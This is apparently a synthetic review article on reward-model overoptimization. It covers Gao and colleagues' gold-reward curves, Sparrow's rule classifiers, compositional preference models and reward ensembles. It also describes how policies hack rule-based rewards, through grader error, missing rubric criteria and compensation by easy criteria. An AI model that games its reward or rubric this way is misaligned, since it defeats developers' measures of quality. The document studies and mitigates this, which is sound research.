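# Overoptimization and robustness of rule-specific and single-score reward models

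## What the two kinds of reward model are and how overoptimization is measured

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. When a language model is trained with one, the model in training, called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to write more answers like those that scored well. The score is only a proxy for what people want. If training optimizes it too far, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. A related term, reward hacking, covers any case where a policy raises its score by moving away from what the score is meant to measure.

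Many reward models give each answer one overall score. Another design, which DeepMind used in its dialogue agent Sparrow in 2022, splits the judgment into named rules and scores each rule separately. The idea is that a list of specific questions should be harder for a policy to cheat on than one vague question. Testing this requires a way to optimize a policy against a reward, a measure of how much optimization has been applied, and a separate measure of answer quality.

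### How a policy learns from a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate answers with the policy, score them with the reward model, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

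The preferences usually come in pairs: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give it in this form, with the letter b here for the noise in people's choices:

P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/b))

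Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a one-half probability of being chosen. If answer i scores one unit higher, people should pick it about 73 percent of the time when b is 1, but only about 55 percent when b is 5. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. The choices are noisy, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 percent.

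In the reinforcement learning step, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a question q and an answer a, the policy then receives

score(q, a) − λ · log[ π(a|q) / π₀(a|q) ]

where π is the trained policy's probability of writing the answer, π₀ is the original model's, and λ sets how much drift costs. Averaged over the answers the policy writes, the log term is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that nothing has changed, and at one nat a typical answer has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start.

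Best-of-n sampling also applies optimization pressure, but without any training. It draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n applies more pressure. The usual formula for the resulting divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 nats at n = 16 to about 4.5 nats at n = 256.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n divergence gives an upper bound, not the exact value. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when each possible answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. This is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of prose and moderate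 n, but not for a yes-or-no question.

### One score or many rules

A single-score reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that produces one number, trained on pairs as above. That number combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else that swayed the annotators, so a reader cannot tell from the score which of them raised it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls such models monolithic and describes them as prone to length bias and to exploitation through style.

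Rule-specific rewards come in several designs. Sparrow's developers trained one classifier that takes a rule's text and a dialogue as input and estimates whether the dialogue breaks the rule. OpenAI's 2024 rule-based rewards replace the classifier with a general language model prompted to judge an answer against a rule, so developers can change a rule by rewriting it. More recent work often uses a separate rubric for each prompt, with a list of weighted criteria.

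Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such a rubric becomes a reward. The grader marks each criterion yes or no. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should have, and criteria with negative weights describe things it should avoid. The reward adds the weights of the wanted things that are present to the absolute weights of the unwanted things that are absent, then divides by the total absolute weight, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

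The policy receives a single number with either design, and that number is still a proxy for what the developers want. Splitting the judgment into rules changes how the number is computed and what an engineer can inspect.

### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimization directly would require people to rate answers at many stages of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, and most later work has borrowed their approach. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n,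 and used the gold model only to check the results.

They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, setting the original model's reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the data:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors drag it back. Both depend on the proxy, and each optimization method has its own pair. Take invented values for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats:

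| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain arrives by n = 16. The peak is flat, so going from 147 samples to 256 costs almost nothing, and the loss shows only much later. At d = 4 the whole gain would be gone. The reinforcement learning curve bends far more slowly. Its peak lies where log d = α/β − 1, and the same two numbers would put that at d ≈ 20, or some 400 nats. (The formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues point out.)

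Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They also found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy model grows, so larger reward models withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, though its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping early, because it did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

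Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. Optimizing the proxy then partly selects for favorable noise, so the gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy suggests. For the gold reward to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

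One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the process on a small scale. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for a single question are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also only a model, as its higher score for the pothole answer shows, and Gao and colleagues name the gap between its labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work.

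### Whether the curves still hold

The general pattern has held up well. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up with openly available models and found the same rise and fall. The problem remained when they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

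The exact formulas have been tested more narrowly. Aouad and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why the early rise is proportional to √KL. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of n draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations. The divergence grows like log n, so quality grows like the square root of the divergence. They also measured how the peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and M between 600 and 300,000, the peak rose linearly with √(log M). The linear fit accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were clean, and about 95 percent when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that the peak rises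 very slowly with more data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

A month later, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) reported a test on human ratings instead of a gold model in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They derived the form A√KL + B·KL for the gain in human-rated quality under gentle optimization. This is the 2022 best-of-n curve with different letters, and B can be positive or negative. They estimated A and B from 30 percent of the rated items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including the B term cut the prediction error by 6 to 34 percent across four datasets, though in the weakest case the improvement could be chance. The test only goes up to 0.10 nats, which is less optimization than best-of-2, at about 0.19 nats.

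Neither work ran reinforcement learning far enough for quality to decline, and neither refitted α and β. They therefore add support for the rising part of the best-of-n curve, while the reinforcement learning curve depends more on the original experiment.

Not every proxy produces a hump in the gold reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. It describes four possible shapes: the gold reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds a simple case. A proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same constant on every answer still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it does no harm. The harm depends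 on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

### Three routes of gaming

For a rule-specific reward, those errors can enter in three places.

*Grader error* occurs when the grader marks a rule as met but the answer does not meet it. Suppose a rule for a shop's replies to customers reads "apologizes and gives the date of the refund". If an answer apologizes but says only that the money is on its way, and the grader still marks the rule as met, the policy learns that it can leave out dates.

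With a *missing rule*, the rubric omits something that matters to quality, though the grader applies the listed rules correctly. For example, if a rubric for a cake recipe asks only for ingredients, quantities and oven temperature, an answer that supplies all three earns full marks even if it tells the cook to add the eggs after baking.

*Compensation* occurs when a policy makes up for missing an important rule by satisfying easier ones. It is possible whenever the reward adds up the scores for each rule, even if the grader is accurate and the list of rules is complete. Suppose someone asks what to do about a burst pipe. "Shut off the water at the main" has a weight of 3, and six smaller items, such as putting down towels and photographing the damage, have a weight of 1 each. An answer that shuts off the water and covers two small items scores 5 out of 9, while an answer that covers all six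 small items but never mentions shutting off the water scores 6. Increasing the weight of the important rule helps, but enough easy items can outweigh any finite weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about weighted sums and gives credit for additional criteria only once the essential ones are met.

Researchers can tell these routes apart by changing one thing at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the answers and the rubric but use stronger graders. If the stronger graders withhold credit that the original grader gave, that suggests grader error. They also compare strong graders that use the rubric with strong judges that don't see it. If the graders favour an answer that the judges rate as worse, the rubric has probably left something out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates compensation by keeping the wording of every criterion and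 changing only how the verdicts are combined.

A single-score model can fail in three similar ways, by misreading an answer, ignoring something important, or letting polish outweigh a mistake. Because it gives only one overall score, nobody can check for each of these faults separately.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A rule-specific reward may outperform a single-score model for reasons other than its rules. One possible reason is a difference in data, since the peak gold reward rises with the number of comparisons. Equal data is hard to define here because single-score models train on pairwise choices, while rule-specific rewards use written rules. A study should at least use the same prompts and a similar amount of human work for both methods, and account for the knowledge a stronger model adds when it writes the rubrics.

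The strength of the grader matters at least as much. Mahmoud and colleagues checked candidate graders on medical criteria against the majority vote of three frontier models. Using the same rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the criteria and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8 percent. An experiment that compares a rubric scored by a very large grader with a small single-score model mostly measures the effect of model size.

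It is hard to apply equal optimization pressure to the two kinds of reward model. The same λ does not give the same pressure, because a rubric reward runs from 0 to 1 while a learned score has no fixed range. KL divergence can measure pressure within one optimization method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. Using best-of-n with the same n for both reward models gives a cleaner comparison, except when scores tie. A short rubric allows only a few distinct scores, and when many answers share the top score, choosing among them at random adds no pressure. Choi and colleagues saw this in some of their human ratings, where 85 to 89 percent of the items shared the top score and best-of-2 moved the distribution by less than 0.10 nats. They also show that two proxies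 with the same average correlation to human judgment can have different gain curves, so accuracy measured before optimization is a poor substitute for the curve. A single checkpoint at the end of training is also a poor substitute, because one method may not have reached its peak while the other has passed it.

Finally, the gold measure has to be independent of both rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal that shares neither its judge nor its rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses criteria from physicians that were kept out of training. The 2022 design did not need an independent gold measure because it compared single-score models with one another, and its gold model wrote the labels they learned from. If a rubric reward were added to that experiment with no other changes, the single-score proxy would have an advantage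 because the gold model had labeled its training data. If the gold measure were instead another rubric in the same style, the rubric reward would have the advantage.

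## 2022: judging each rule separately in DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind presented the dialogue agent Sparrow in September 2022, a month before Gao and colleagues published their overoptimization curves. Sparrow answers questions, searches the web when it needs facts, and shows the evidence it found. Its developers built it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using one reward model trained on people's preferences between answers and another that estimates whether an answer breaks a given rule. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept.

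### From three aims to 23 rules

DeepMind wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless. Those goals are too broad for a rater to know what to look for, so DeepMind studied earlier work on the harms of language models, consulted experts and wrote 23 rules in plain English. Some forbid threats, insults and stereotypes. Others forbid giving medical, legal or financial advice, or pretending to be a person. DeepMind calls the list preliminary and expects a fuller one to need input from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists and the people affected.

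Much of "helpful" stayed outside the rules and entered training through the preference model instead.

"Correct" was the hardest aim to turn into a question for raters, because checking an answer's facts is difficult even for experts. The developers instead asked the narrower questions of whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence shown with it supported it. Raters said yes to both for 78 percent of the answers that Sparrow gave with evidence. An answer can pass both tests and still be false, for example if it repeats a mistaken web page. Some of the researchers therefore fact-checked a small sample themselves, using 100 ordinary dialogues with Sparrow and 100 with a version of Chinchilla that had no search. They rated 82 percent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63 percent for the other model. However, they were grading their own system, and the people who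 held these dialogues had not tried to make Sparrow fail.

### How people and the rule model judged a rule

To collect examples of broken rules, the developers gave each rater one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, a method they call adversarial probing. For the rule against financial advice, a rater might mention a small inheritance and ask which shares a sensible person would buy. After the conversation, the rater marked on a scale how clearly Sparrow had broken or followed the rule, with "unsure" as an option.

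DeepMind used these ratings to train the rule model, a classifier that takes the text of a rule and a dialogue as input. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the dialogue is to follow the rule. One model handles all the rules, so examples of insults may also help it recognize hateful remarks.

The method needs a lot of human annotation. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that Sparrow used more than 14,000 annotated conversations. They also warn that distilling rules into a reward model can lose part of the behavior the rules specify.

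### One broken rule among many

Sparrow's developers combined the preference score and the rule scores in two different ways. When Sparrow answers a user, it writes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest reranking score:

reranking score = p × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is a term that rises with the preference model's score, and r₁ to rₙ are the scores for the n rules. The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the rule scores. During reinforcement learning, the core of the reward is a sum:

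training reward = z + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

where z is the preference score after normalization, which puts it on a standard scale.

The two formulas give different results when an answer badly breaks one rule. Suppose there are 23 rules and an answer scores 0.95 on 22 of them. The table shows how the results change as the score on the last rule falls.

| Score on the last rule | Ordinary mean (training) | Geometric mean (reranking) |
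|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 |

In training, breaking one rule lowers the policy's reward by about 0.04, however serious the rule is. If normalization gives the preference scores a standard deviation of one, a preference score 0.04 standard deviations higher fully compensates for the penalty.

The geometric mean is stricter, and it acts as a veto when a rule's score is exactly zero, but classifiers rarely give an exact zero. A score of 0.05, which indicates a likely violation, lowers the reranking score by only 12 percent. A candidate with p = 0.7 and one such violation would score 0.59, while a clean candidate with p = 0.6 would score 0.57, so Sparrow would pick the one that broke the rule. A longer list of rules weakens the penalty further, because each rule's exponent shrinks.

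### Specific rules against one general rule

Other developers at the time used a broad definition of harm or trained a single model for all harms. Sparrow's developers tested whether their finer division was worthwhile by comparing it with one general rule against statements that could be considered harmful. They collected 1,078 dialogues with a prompted version of Chinchilla that had no Sparrow training, sometimes using a less safe prompt to make violations easier to elicit. In 538 dialogues, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break the general rule, and their instructions listed the specific harms as examples. Other raters then judged every dialogue against every rule, including the general one. For each dialogue, two raters judged each rule, and no rater judged more than five rules.

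Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule were more likely to produce a violation of that rule than raters who tried to elicit harm in general. The difference was especially large for rules such as the one on financial advice. Few people asked to provoke harm think of financial advice, even when it is on a list in front of them. Developers can therefore use specific rules to direct raters to the kinds of violation for which they have too few examples.

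Specific questions also made raters agree more. The developers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the ratings with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters agree no more than chance would predict. Because alpha corrects for chance, the same rate of disagreement gives a lower alpha when violations are rare. For example, two raters might disagree on 12 percent of dialogues. If half of their judgments are "broken", chance alone would produce 50 percent disagreement, so alpha is 0.76. If only a fifth are "broken", chance would produce 32 percent disagreement, and alpha falls to 0.63.

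To compare the specific rules with the general rule, the developers merged the specific judgments into a single judgment of whether the dialogue broke any specific harm rule. Alpha was 0.53 for the merged judgment (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). Both values are low, since social scientists often want at least 0.8 and accept values down to about 0.67 only for tentative conclusions. Part of the gain from merging may come from extra effort, because covering all the specific rules took several pairs of raters, while one pair could answer the general question.

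A reward model trained on these labels inherits their noise, so the developers next compared two classifiers. They took the 538 dialogues that targeted specific rules, used 70 percent for training (about 377) and kept the rest (about 161) for testing. They counted a rule as broken if at least one of its two raters thought so. They trained the general classifier on a single label, "unsafe", which applied whenever a dialogue broke any rule, and the rule model on a separate label for each rule. They then tested how well both detected whether a dialogue broke any rule. The rule model's score for this test was its highest violation probability across the rules, so a dialogue with probabilities of 0.1 for insults, 0.2 for stereotypes and 0.8 for medical advice would get 0.8.

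The measure of success was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of violations a classifier catches against the share of harmless dialogues it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher violation score than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. For example, if three violations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless dialogues score 0.5 and 0.2, the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is about 0.83.

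| Training data | Rule model (AUC) | General harm classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| All training dialogues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of them | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule model did better with half the dialogues than the general classifier did with all of them. One likely reason is that the rule model is given the rule's text, which describes what to look for, while the general classifier has to learn from a few hundred examples what a share tip and an insult have in common. Needing fewer training examples also benefits people, since each one may require someone to provoke and read abusive text.

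The comparison favors specific rules, but the two models also differed in their labels and training methods. The rule model received a label for each rule, while the general classifier received one label for the whole dialogue, so the rule model got more information from the same dialogues. The developers used instruction tuning to train the rule model to answer a written question about the rule, whereas the general classifier had a new output layer on top of the language model. Instruction tuning may make better use of what the language model had already learned. The test set was also small. If about half of its dialogues broke a rule, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than the measured 0.08.

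The general classifier is also only a partial substitute for a single-score reward model. It gives one number for all harms, but it was trained on labels of harm rather than preferences between answers.

### Sparrow under attack

In the main safety test, raters tried to make Sparrow break one of the first 18 rules and succeeded in 8 percent of dialogues. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often under similar probing.

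The 8 percent figure is for the version of Sparrow that combined reinforcement learning with reranking of eight candidates. This version had the best combination of resistance to probing and preference among raters. Reranking made people more likely to prefer the answers of every model the developers tried it on, while reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good dialogue both reduced violations compared with the prompted baseline.

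The developers also varied the reward used in reinforcement learning, and found that combining the preference and rule rewards gave a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than using either alone. These aims can conflict. An agent that replies "I can't answer that" to everything is harmless but nearly useless, while hostile users can manipulate an agent that always engages into giving harmful replies. A reward based only on rules about harm gives no credit for a useful answer, and one based only on preferences depends on what raters happen to notice.

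Results differed by rule, which the average of 8 percent does not show. Sparrow resisted attack better than the baselines on most rules, but it showed no improvement on the five rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The developers offered three possible explanations.

- *Search results.* Sparrow often found convincing web pages in support of medical or financial answers, and even of stereotypes, because the developers did not block forums.
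- *Too little data.* To protect raters' well-being, the developers had collected fewer examples for some rules, including all five of these.
- *Conflicting preferences.* Many of the people who chose between answers had never done the probing or rule-rating tasks, so they may have picked answers that broke rules without knowing it.

If a shortage of data caused the problem, the likely fault is grader error, since a classifier trained on few examples of microaggressions will miss many of them. The other two explanations suggest compensation. For example, people like a well-sourced medical answer, and in the training reward that can outweigh the small penalty for giving medical advice. The developers did not test the explanations separately. Retraining with more data on the five rules would have tested the data shortage, and retraining with preferences from people who knew the rules would have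 tested one of the other two explanations.

Human raters, not the rule model, produced the breakdown. Researchers could produce the same breakdown for a policy trained on a general harm classifier if raters still judged each rule. Separate rules make the breakdown easier to act on, because a developer who sees that Sparrow gives too much legal advice can have raters collect examples for that rule or change its weight in the reward.

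These experiments measured a classifier's accuracy and the policy's resistance to hostile users, but did not test whether the rule model remains reliable under heavy optimization. Both classifiers in the AUC comparison judged dialogues with a prompted model that had not been trained against either of them, so the AUC figures cannot show how either would score the unfamiliar answers that heavy optimization produces. Hostile users apply a different kind of pressure than optimization does, because they search for questions that bring out bad answers.

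The 8 percent figure comes from human judgments, so it can serve as a gold measure separate from the proxy reward. But it describes only the end of one training run, followed by a choice among eight candidates. By the usual best-of-n formula, that choice adds about 1.2 nats of divergence, while the best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues run up to about 10 nats. The developers did not report human violation rates at many stages of training, which they would have needed to find a peak. They also did not report results for a second policy trained against the general harm classifier for just as long, which they would have needed to compare the two kinds of reward.

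### Harms that the rules could not catch

Specific rules leave gaps, and the general rule was a good way to find them. Among 566 dialogues in which raters probed for harm in general, at least 19 (about 3 percent) contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. (The developers' earlier comparison included only 540 of these dialogues.) All the new harms were either misinformation or information hazards, which are answers that may be true but cause harm by revealing something. A policy could produce such answers and still get the highest score from a rule model that judged every specific rule correctly. The developers suggest keeping a general rule as a catch-all, so that each new kind of harm raters find with it can become a specific rule.

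Other harms, which the developers call distributional harms, appear only across many answers. An answer claiming that women make bad scientists would break Sparrow's rule against stereotypes. But if Sparrow named mostly men when users asked about notable scientists, each answer would follow the rule even though the answers as a whole were biased.

They looked for such bias with three existing sets of questions, Winogender, Winobias and BBQ. The first two test how a model links a pronoun to a person in a sentence, such as whether it links "she" to the nurse rather than the surgeon. BBQ questions are about people in a situation described in a few sentences, and some are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a model might be asked which of two customers at a checkout, one older and one younger, could not work the card reader, when the description doesn't include the answer. A model that names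 the older customer is relying on a stereotype.

The bias scores were above zero on all three sets, meaning the models chose answers that reinforce stereotypes more often than answers that challenge them. Reinforcement learning raised the score significantly on BBQ's ambiguous questions and slightly on Winogender. The training that cut rule violations under probing also increased a bias that the rules were partly meant to prevent. Earlier researchers had seen a similar effect outside dialogue, where efforts to make single outputs less toxic increased bias across many outputs.

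More rules of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the rule model scores one dialogue at a time. Measuring how often women appear among the scientists Sparrow names would require scoring a large batch of answers together. A single-score reward model that scores one answer at a time has the same limitation.

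## 2023: the first overoptimization tests of decomposed scores

DeepMind's tests of Sparrow did not settle how well a reward built from separate judgments holds up under optimization. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski et al., 2023) compared such a reward with a standard single-score model under best-of-n sampling. Its questions were much broader than Sparrow's rules and were the same for every answer.

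### A preference score built from 13 questions

A compositional preference model starts by asking a language model 13 questions about an answer, for example whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or repeats itself. The language model replies to each question with a number from 1 to 10. Go and colleagues added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature and put all the features on a standard scale with mean 0 and variance 1. They then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices between pairs of answers:

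P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(xₖ₁ − xₖ₂)))

Here xₖ₁ and xₖ₂ are the two answers' scores on feature k, and wₖ is the weight of that feature. The equation is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of feature scores as each answer's score. The preference data determine only the 14 weights, because the language model that scores the features is not trained further.

Go and colleagues took 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (replies to questions that people posted online). They tried two models for scoring the features, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Their standard reward model was Flan-T5-XL with a new output layer, fine-tuned on the comparisons, so both methods used the same base model and preference data. The policy was a smaller Flan-T5 with 780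 million parameters, which generated 256 answers to each of 100 prompts.

### Agreement between halves of the data

Go and colleagues first tested whether a reward model depends on which comparisons it learns from. They split the data into two halves of 10,000 and trained one copy of each reward model on each half. They used copy A to choose the best of n answers, then compared its score for the chosen answer with copy B's. With the standard model, the gap between the two scores widened as n grew. The compositional models' scores stayed much closer together, even at n = 256. Compositional models also became stable at about 500 comparisons, while standard models trained on so few gave very different scores.

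A rough calculation shows why. If the features were independent, the standard error of each weight would be about 0.014 with 10,000 comparisons and about 0.06 with 500. The largest weights were between 0.2 and 0.4, so chance could not change them much. The features were mostly positively correlated, though, which makes the individual weights less certain. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts billions of parameters, enough to fit chance patterns in the data. If several preferred answers in one half happen to open with "Great question", copy A may learn to reward that opening. Best-of-n sampling then selects answers that use it, but copy B does not score them higher for it.

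Having few weights does not correct mistakes in the feature scores. Both compositional copies use the same scorer, so they agree even where it is wrong. The regression can lower the weight of a whole feature, but it cannot correct the score of one answer, so more preference data would not remove these errors. Go and colleagues give an example with GPT-3.5 as the scorer. An answer that credited the Mona Lisa to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century scored 0.28 standard deviations above average for factual correctness. It also scored as high for detail as a correct answer that named Leonardo da Vinci.

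The weighted sum also lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another. With Flan-T5 as the scorer, the fitted weights on HH-RLHF were 0.244 for detail and 0.227 for factual correctness. An answer that loses one standard deviation of correctness and gains one of detail therefore gets a slightly higher reward.

### The gap between proxy and gold

Go and colleagues tested for overoptimization by following the method of Gao and colleagues. Their gold models in this test were two versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, that other developers had fine-tuned on larger preference datasets.

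As n increased, the proxy score diverged from the gold score for every method, but the gap was smaller for the compositional models and appeared at larger values of n. Go and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores across values of n. Since the average proxy score always rises with n, this correlation measures how consistently the gold score rises with n. A value of 1 means that the gold score rose at every step.

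The compositional model's correlation was 0.93 on both datasets with Flan-T5 as the scorer. The standard model's was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and only 0.06 on SHP, where more optimization brought no consistent improvement. The compositional model with GPT-3.5 reached 0.98 or more, but cost limited that test to n = 16, or about 1.8 nats. Overoptimization has barely begun at that point in most experiments, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-3.5 would perform at n = 256.

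This is the clearest evidence from 2023 that a decomposed score can withstand more optimization than a single-score model with the same base model and data. The test applied only modest optimization pressure, since best-of-256 sampling adds about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. Go and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further, and their policy was small even for its time.

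### How much of the gain came from decomposition

The gold models are themselves single-score reward models, so Go and colleagues also used an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, which they chose because it had not scored any features. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude compared that pick with a random answer from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude preferred the reward model's pick, with standard errors where Go and colleagues repeated the sampling.

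| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| 14 features, Flan-T5 | 0.742 ± 0.034 | 0.580 ± 0.045 |
| Helpfulness question only, Flan-T5 | 0.707 ± 0.030 | not tested |
| Standard single-score model | 0.588 ± 0.030 | 0.564 ± 0.037 |

On HH-RLHF, the compositional model clearly beat the standard model with the same base. On SHP, the difference was far smaller than the standard errors.

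The third row, which matters most for interpreting the result, shows a model that Go and colleagues examined in response to a reviewer's question. It scored answers only on helpfulness, a single overall judgment. It won 0.707 of its comparisons, so about three quarters of the improvement over the standard model came from prompting a language model for a score instead of fine-tuning it to produce one. Adding the other 13 features raised the win rate by 0.035, less than the uncertainty in the difference. The best result, 0.754, came from using six features.

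Go and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small for the standard model to become robust, while the prompted model could draw on its general training. If so, a larger preference dataset might narrow the gap. They did not run the gold-model test on the single helpfulness question, so decomposition may still help more at n = 256 than it did at n = 16.

Paraphrasing all the questions with GPT-3.5 made little difference. The win rate with Flan-T5 was 0.717, within the margin of error of the original. The choice of scorer mattered more, and win rates rose steadily as Go and colleagues increased its size from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features automatically. It matched the handwritten set with the same number of features and did better with more.

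The separate scores also let an engineer see how optimization affects each quality. As n increased, the chosen answers improved more in detail and attention to the user's context than in readability.

### Ensembles of single-score models

Other researchers kept the single overall score and tried to make it more reliable by training several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores in three ways:

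- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, so that one skeptical model is enough to hold a reward down
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement

Suppose four models give an answer a score of 2 and a fifth, flawed model gives it 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third method gives 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If all five models give another answer 2.5, the mean ranks the answer that exploits the flaw higher, while the other two methods rank it lower.

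Coste and colleagues tested these methods with best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, using the mean led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. Compared with the average single reward model, all three methods raised the final gold reward, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

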